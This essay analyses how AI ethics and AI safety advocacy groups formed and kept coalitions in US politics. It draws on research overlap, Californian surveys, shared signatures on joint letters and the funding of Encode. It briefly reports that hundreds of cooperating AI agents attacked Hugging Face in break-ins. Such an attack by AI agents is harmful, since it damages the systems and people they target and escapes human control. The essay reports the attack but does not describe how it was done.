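If the two sides united because they cared about the same problems, their research should show some overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for it in 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers went back to 2018 and came from the two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories, first from a list made for the paper's own field and then from a combined list. The overlap consists of the categories from one field that often suited papers from the other.

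They highlight seven shared risks:

- models whose workings nobody can explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- failures on unfamiliar data
- malicious use

Several of these resemble what the coalitions asked for, especially outside evaluation and disclosure. An AI model coded the 163 papers that engaged most with the other field or combined ideas from both. The most common theme, found in about three-quarters of the papers from each field, was that claims about safety need better evidence. This may help explain why campaigns that otherwise had little in common kept calling for independent audits.

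But shared research problems are a poor guide to which groups campaign together. Sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots drew the two sides together in politics, yet neither is among the seven shared problems. The taxonomies split the chatbot problem, listing emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics and sycophancy under safety, although the Raines' lawsuit describes both. Only six of the 163 papers covered the danger from many AI systems acting together, making it the rarest of the 15 themes. A year later, hundreds of cooperating agents attacked Hugging Face, and consumer groups signed letters about the attack.

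The two sides can also agree about evidence but differ in their interest in regulation. Among papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight with real powers, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics did. These numbers are small, and nobody checked the model's coding of themes against an independent reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out funding and lobbying, which they suspect may be the main causes of the most hostile papers.

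### What the public fears

Public opinion gives organisers another reason to favour one description over others. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,601 Californian adults in June and July 2025 which risks worried them most. YouGov ran the survey in English and Spanish, and the margin of error was 3.4 points.

| Risk | Share of Californians who named it |
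|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | 72% |
| Spam or fraud | 65% |
| False content, such as deepfakes | 58% |
| Loss of human control of AI | 56% |
| Harmful content, including non-consensual intimate imagery, bullying and hate speech | 53% |
| Bias or discrimination | 48% |
| Chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 38% |

A year before the break-ins, loss of control worried roughly as many people as harmful content did, even though it is the fear most often dismissed as science fiction. Concern about weapons was 18 points lower, although they are also a catastrophic risk. Klaus and colleagues suggest that people may know less about the danger from weapons. Campaigners who fear catastrophe therefore do not always need to tie their case to a more popular cause, but public concern depends on which catastrophe they describe.

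We cannot tell from the survey whether people rank catastrophe above child safety, because it had no separate question about children. In the American poll that Transformer cited, people had to choose between protecting children and growth in the technology sector, not between protecting children and human survival. Child safety is plainly popular, but neither result shows that the public would put it first.

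Distrust of companies may be a better basis for an alliance than any single risk. *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) describes a statewide survey, focus groups and interviews from May and June 2025. The researchers sorted Californians into five groups by outlook, most of which were deeply sceptical of industry-led solutions. Seventy per cent of Californians wanted strong, enforceable laws. Stone gives no sample size, and TechEquity, which helped run the project, later signed the June 2026 letter against preemption, so these figures deserve more caution than Carnegie's.

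One of Stone's groups, the "Alarmed Populists", made up 19% of Californians. They saw AI both as a force that could act on its own and as something that unaccountable elites had unleashed. Academics have argued for years about whether talk of autonomous machines hides the people responsible for them, but these voters saw no conflict between the two views. The messages that worked best with them described concretely who was doing what and with what consequences, as the July letter about OpenAI did.

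### Did organisers build the coalitions?

All of these features describe the incident or the demand. A rival explanation is that organisations, funders and lobbyists built the coalitions and the incidents only gave them an occasion to act. In its favour, most of the 20 organisations on the letter of 16 September 2026, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, had signed an earlier joint letter. Eight had signed the June letter against preemption, before the attack on Hugging Face. If the two branches of Demand Progress count as one, 12 of the 20 had signed the June letter, the July letter or both.

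Organisers were also behind some appeals that seemed to come from elsewhere. In 2025 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year moratorium. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, the letter's organisers included Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Transparency Coalition. The lawmakers may have been entirely sincere, but someone had to write the letter and find people to sign it.

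The essay *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) gives a less flattering account of motives. Its author, a journalist, watched unions, environmentalists and social conservatives rush to produce AI plans in the spring of 2026, and concluded that people were using AI to justify policies they already wanted. The author also recalls AI safety people dismissing "short-term harms" in early 2025, and notes that some safety organisations later sought unlikely partners to help them win a pause. These are one observer's impressions of Washington, and although they fit ControlAI's stated hopes for the deepfake campaign, they do not show how common such calculations were.

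The political calendar also gives reason to doubt that the break-ins alone produced the September letter. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft of a bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks, so groups that wanted to influence the text had to comment then. The signatories also cited whistleblowers, not only the break-ins. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October, a month before the midterm elections, Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter, threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation.

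Two cases give the most direct evidence that organisers matter. SB 1047 had experienced organisers and gained a broad coalition without an incident. Grok was a huge incident, but consumer and women's groups organised the letters, and the catastrophic-risk groups did not take part.

Organisers alone cannot easily account for the September letter's wording, because Americans for Responsible Innovation published both that letter and the February one. The February signatories compared preemption with a liability shield, while the September signatories called the risks to humanity "plausibly existential". The break-ins are the obvious candidate for what caused the change, but the signatories had changed too, and a letter about a frontier AI bill would naturally say more about catastrophe than one about Section 230.

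The two explanations also overlap. Snow and colleagues found that bridging depends on outreach through organisations and personal networks, so someone has to take the argument from one group to another. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people say openly when they agree with the other side, because colleagues who privately agree may think they are alone. Buolamwini did this in 2024. The incident gave her a reason to sign a letter, but an organiser still had to offer her one she could accept.

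### What would settle the question

Invitation lists would help most, because they would show who refused to sign and who was never asked. At present a missing signature can mean either. Dated drafts would show whether campaigners had written their demands before an incident and only added a new opening afterwards. Grant records would show whether groups joined after receiving money from the same funders. Encode's funding has drawn accusations, but a donor can support two organisations without having brought them together.

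If coalitions depend mainly on their organisers, the groups that sign a letter should tend to have earlier contacts and shared funding, and similar incidents should produce different coalitions depending on who writes the letter. If coalitions depend mainly on the features of the incident, groups with no earlier contact should also join, and similar incidents should produce similar coalitions whoever organises them. Researchers could test part of this by sending advocacy groups versions of a letter with and without a forecast and comparing the replies.

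The cases in the table are not enough to settle which features matter. Seven features that are either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only eight rows, and several involve the same organisations. Some marks are also debatable. If Encode does not count as a catastrophic-risk group, the alliance behind AB 1064 no longer joins the two sides. Even the comparison between the 2024 deepfake campaign and Grok is flawed, because the remedy and the organisers both changed, and either change could explain why the Future of Life Institute was missing the second time.

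Sociologists have had this difficulty with framing for decades. Benford (1997), who helped develop the theory of frame alignment, complained that the field still lacked systematic empirical studies. Researchers can easily look at a successful coalition and find a frame that seems to have united it. The cases here are also mostly ones that people remember because campaigners drew attention to them. A fair test would begin with a list of AI incidents compiled by someone who didn't know what campaigners did next, including the many that led to no joint letter.

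## Whether the alliances lasted

The simplest way to check whether an alliance lasted is to compare the signatories of earlier and later letters. In August 2025, 15 groups asked for an investigation of Grok's image generator, and in September 2026, 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding rules on frontier AI. Three signed both letters, according to the lists published by the Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Responsible Innovation: Common Sense Media, Encode AI and the Tech Oversight Project. The other 12 groups that signed the Grok letter, mostly consumer, privacy and anti-exploitation groups, had less reason to sign a letter about frontier models, so their absence is not evidence of a quarrel.

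Two more letters extend the comparison. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), signed by about 140 organisations, opposed the ten-year moratorium. Demand Progress sent it on 19 May 2025, two days before the 77-organisation letter that Common Sense Media and Encode helped to lead. The other is Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, the July 2026 letter about the Hugging Face break-in. The table shows how many signatories each pair of letters shares, counting Demand Progress and its Action arm as one.

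| | Grok, August 2025 (15) | Hugging Face, July 2026 (over 40) | Frontier AI, September 2026 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 (about 140) | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Grok, August 2025 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 2 | – | 10 |

Only Encode and the Tech Oversight Project signed all four letters. Relative to their number of signatories, the last two letters overlap the most. They came seven weeks apart and dealt with much the same subject. The May 2025 letter shares many names with the others partly because its list of signatories is so long.

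The signatories of the March 2026 letter asking OpenAI to withdraw its ballot measure are harder to count in full, because EPIC announced the letter without listing the others. Encode and EPIC both signed it and had both joined the Grok filing, but only Encode went on to sign in September. Common Cause (2026) published the critics' letter of 4 February, which lists all eight signatories. Six of their organisations had signed the May 2025 letter, counting state and advocacy branches with their parent organisations. The other two, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Protect Young Eyes, signed letters against the moratorium that June. Common Sense Media had also signed these letters, so all eight had sided with it against the moratorium before they opposed its deal with OpenAI.

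The lists also show when AI ethics researchers took part. DAIR and Data & Society signed the May 2025 letter alongside Encode. On 30 June 2025, Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute both signed a letter against the moratorium. That letter united the two sides more clearly than the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act, which Data & Society signed but the Future of Life Institute did not. The research institutes signed letters defending state laws, but they did not join their allies in signing the July and September letters about AI agents.

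### What signature counts leave out

Some groups make the same demand separately. The Leadership Conference, an alliance of more than 240 civil-rights organisations, signed the May 2025 letter but also sent the Senate its own, with more than 50 signatures. Comparing only the best-known letters would miss most of those groups. The list of signatories can also change because a letter has a different organiser.

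Personal connections also matter, but a list of organisations does not record them. A policy adviser who changes jobs may bring a new employer into an old alliance. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of research on protest movements, describes a study of Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war. Past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined it.

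Much of the work also happens in private. Encode says it built and still runs the coalition against federal attempts to block state AI laws. If so, someone was keeping the groups in touch between letters. But a group whose name appears four times may have done little else.

### How each alliance fared

ControlAI moved on from the deepfake campaign. Supporters of SB 243 split when lawmakers weakened the bill, and child-safety groups split over working with OpenAI. Opponents of preemption held together.

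ControlAI broke away most completely, and by March 2025 it had begun a campaign on superintelligence. The two splits did less lasting damage. Encode and Fairplay had opposed Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI, but within months Encode and Common Sense Media both supported SB 1119. Legislators had written that bill, which removed most of the reason for the dispute. In September 2026 Encode and Common Sense Media also both signed the letter on frontier AI.

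The coalition against preemption lasted longest. When Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in the autumn of 2025, more than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. Their letter repeated, almost word for word, a long sentence from May that listed unfair rents, civil-rights violations, cyberattacks and biological weapons as possible results of blocking state laws. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reports that Demand Progress also organised the June 2026 letter. The drop from 250 to 130 does not necessarily mean that support had fallen, since the two letters concerned different bills. A smaller core of Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led the May letter of 77 organisations and also signed another letter against a moratorium with the National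 Center on Sexual Exploitation.

Politicians formed an even wider alliance with a narrower purpose. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes a "horseshoe coalition" in which Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing the moratorium. Child-safety groups had also opposed it, but Paul later blocked the Kids Online Safety Act, which shows the limits of that alliance.

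### Alliances for one event and alliances that last

In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) use the term "event coalition" for organisations that come together around a particular protest. They compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. Common interests and a common frame were necessary but not sufficient. Representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, make believable promises to contribute them, and be able to settle the tensions that followed.

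Signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to spend money or lend staff, so most of the joint letters on AI were easy to assemble and are weak evidence of a lasting partnership. Sponsoring SB 1047 took much more commitment, and two of its three sponsors worked together again on SB 53.

Van Dyke and Amos distinguish event coalitions from two longer-lived arrangements. In the first, groups work together on several occasions but keep their own structures and goals, and in the second, they form a named alliance. The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes had a name and a membership, but ControlAI left after about four months. The opponents of preemption fit the first arrangement. The September 2026 letter is closest to an event coalition so far, although half of its organisations had already worked together in July.

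Allies do not always need the same reasons for working together. Van Dyke and Amos cite Haydu's study of the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, which found that the coalition's variety of motives helped it grow. Western farmers joined because they feared big business in the East, women in the temperance movement because they thought impure food led to drinking, and the National Consumers' League because it saw protecting the household as women's work. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that a loose alliance can manage with little shared ideology, but that groups who meet often and plan together need more.

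This fits the AI cases fairly well. Supporters' different reasons for backing the 2024 deepfake letter did it no harm, but such differences mattered for SB 243 and the ballot measure, when supporters had to decide which protections they could give up.

The same research suggests that the surviving coalition could end if its opponents stopped threatening it. One American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem. Similarly, if Congress set minimum federal standards and left states free to go further, the groups opposing preemption would have what they wanted and lose their main reason to cooperate.

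Money might also run out. A network of unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin survived for ten years with staff and other union support, then collapsed when that support declined and old disagreements resurfaced. Or a new issue might become too important to ignore. Feminists for Life worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and sexual violence in the early 1970s. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion central to the women's movement, the group's opposition to abortion ended that cooperation.

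Van Dyke and Amos draw mostly on protest movements, whereas the AI coalitions mainly lobby. But they note that lobbying coalitions in American government are unusually volatile and have to keep adapting to elections, resources and policy. Common Sense Media and Encode returned to the same side within months, which is consistent with that pattern.

### Issues that could divide the allies

A ban on superintelligence is the clearest test of whether the alliances lasted. The Future of Life Institute has asked for one and ControlAI now campaigns full-time on the danger of superintelligence, while Gebru considers the claims of existential risk behind such a ban overblown. Encode takes a middle position. On its website, it warns that AI could "entirely escape human control", among other dangers, but describes itself as "pro-human pro-AI". The laws it lists as successes require transparency, audits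 or whistleblower protection, and none bans any type of AI.

Justen thinks AI ethics has merged into a broader left-leaning movement that dislikes existing AI products more than most AI safety advocates do. This is an observer's impression, and Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre whose funders include Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI safety. But if he is right, a ban on superintelligence would offer these critics as little as the 2023 pause letter did.

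Advocates from both camps have already agreed on one limit to military AI. Congress passed a provision in the defence policy act for 2025 that keeps decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Encode helped develop it and led a coalition of former defence officials, AI safety researchers, arms-control experts and civil-society organisations. People who distrust current software and people who fear future systems can both want a human to authorise a nuclear launch.

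In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, so it has long had reason to favour the first limit. In 2024, researchers at the AI Now Institute went further, arguing that a focus on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers had obscured the use of AI for military surveillance and targeting, and that it might be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems. The two positions overlap on autonomous weapons, but a contract that rules out two uses would not satisfy someone who objects to the military using commercial models at all.

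Age verification divides ethics advocates from each other more than from catastrophic-risk advocates. Common Sense Media wanted the ballot measure to require age-assurance technology, which estimates or checks whether a user is a child. The February critics wanted stricter rules rather than fewer checks. They complained that the measure would let AI companies use their own systems instead of the framework in California's AB 1043, which would make that framework optional and make it less clear when a company knows that a user is a child. Adam's Law, the 2026 chatbot law, relies on the state's age signal, as the critics preferred.

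Digital-rights groups such as EFF oppose mandatory age checks because they can require adults as well as children to hand over personal information and can make anonymous speech harder. An alliance that includes both digital-rights and child-safety groups can agree more easily on defending a state's right to pass AI laws than on a law to protect children. Catastrophic-risk groups could stay out of that disagreement, but this would be harder for Encode, which also works on children's safety.

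Protecting AI systems for their own sake could cause a deeper disagreement. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that some AI systems might soon be conscious or otherwise matter morally, and that companies should start assessing them for signs of this. Gebru and Mitchell had warned in 2022, after a Google engineer declared a chatbot sentient, that people were mistaking fluent language for a mind and that talk of sentience distracted from harm to humans. Long and Sebo do not represent catastrophic-risk groups, and some of those groups may have their own doubts because legal protection for an AI system could make it harder to shut down. None of the joint letters in the table asked for such protection, so the allies have not yet had to take sides on it.

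### The groups that connect the two sides

Coalition researchers emphasise "bridge builders", people with ties to several organisations. Some organisations also connect movements, because they work on several issues and employ people from different movements. Encode fits this description best. It began with algorithmic bias, demanded safeguards for chatbots soon after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, and helped to pass laws on deepfakes and frontier AI. In 2024 it called itself the world's largest youth movement for safe and responsible AI, with 1,300 members, but by 2026 it described itself as a small advocacy team.

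In August 2025, Encode also published an open letter about OpenAI's plans to restructure. Its organisers included the Midas Project and a coalition of Californian non-profit, philanthropic and labour groups. The letter concerned who would control OpenAI, which matters both to people who fear concentrated wealth and to people who fear unsafe AI.

Other groups connect the sides in narrower ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the December 2024 deepfake letter with Encode and published the letters of February and September 2026. The Center for Humane Technology opposed the ballot measure, and its co-founder Tristan Harris signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The Tech Oversight Project signed all four letters in the table, though it campaigns to regulate technology companies and is not an AI safety group. Its record suggests that a group can connect the two sides without belonging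 to both if it is consistently interested in holding companies responsible.

### Who funds Encode

Encode's mix of funders matches its mix of causes. Its *Donate* page names seven institutional funders. Two, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also finance a lot of AI safety work. The other five are America's Promise Alliance, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, and the Archewell, Heising-Simons and We Are Family foundations. Archewell is the foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, but has accepted donations from those companies' ordinary employees.

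The page gives no amounts, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended $516,000 for Encode from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute co-founder who signed the 2024 deepfake letter. The fund asked outside evaluators to recommend grants in three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $504,000 of Encode's total, and Fairness Track evaluators for none of it.

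The fund says evaluators often crossed the boundaries between tracks, which made the distinctions less meaningful, so it doesn't follow that evaluators interested in fairness had rejected Encode. The Fairness Track's evaluators included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had measured the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research. They and their colleague recommended $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell and the same amount for FAR.AI, an AI safety group.

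These records partly confirm the claims about Encode's funding in The Dossier, the newsletter that accused Encode of using children as cover. Encode lists the Future of Life Institute as a donor, but not Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), through which Dustin Moskovitz has financed much of the AI safety movement. Money from Coefficient Giving could still have reached Encode indirectly, but the published lists do not show that it did.

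In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, which had both criticized its restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it was standard procedure for a sheriff's deputy to deliver subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, who accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

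OpenAI asked in particular about Elon Musk, who was suing the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that the documents it wanted about Musk's role in Encode did not exist. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, also denied receiving money from Musk. The Musk Foundation did give money to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, and the institute has funded Encode, but that does not show that Musk directed Encode's work. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a rival was paying its critics. But it also demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and other advocacy groups, which went well beyond that question and could have discouraged the private coordination that coalitions depend on.

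Four of the 20 organisations on the September 2026 letter, Encode, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project, were recommended for grants totalling about $2.6 million in Tallinn's 2025 funding round. Some of that money depended on the groups finding matching donations. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media do not appear in the round. Tallinn's grants may therefore help explain how the safety groups could campaign, but not why the consumer and child-safety groups joined them.
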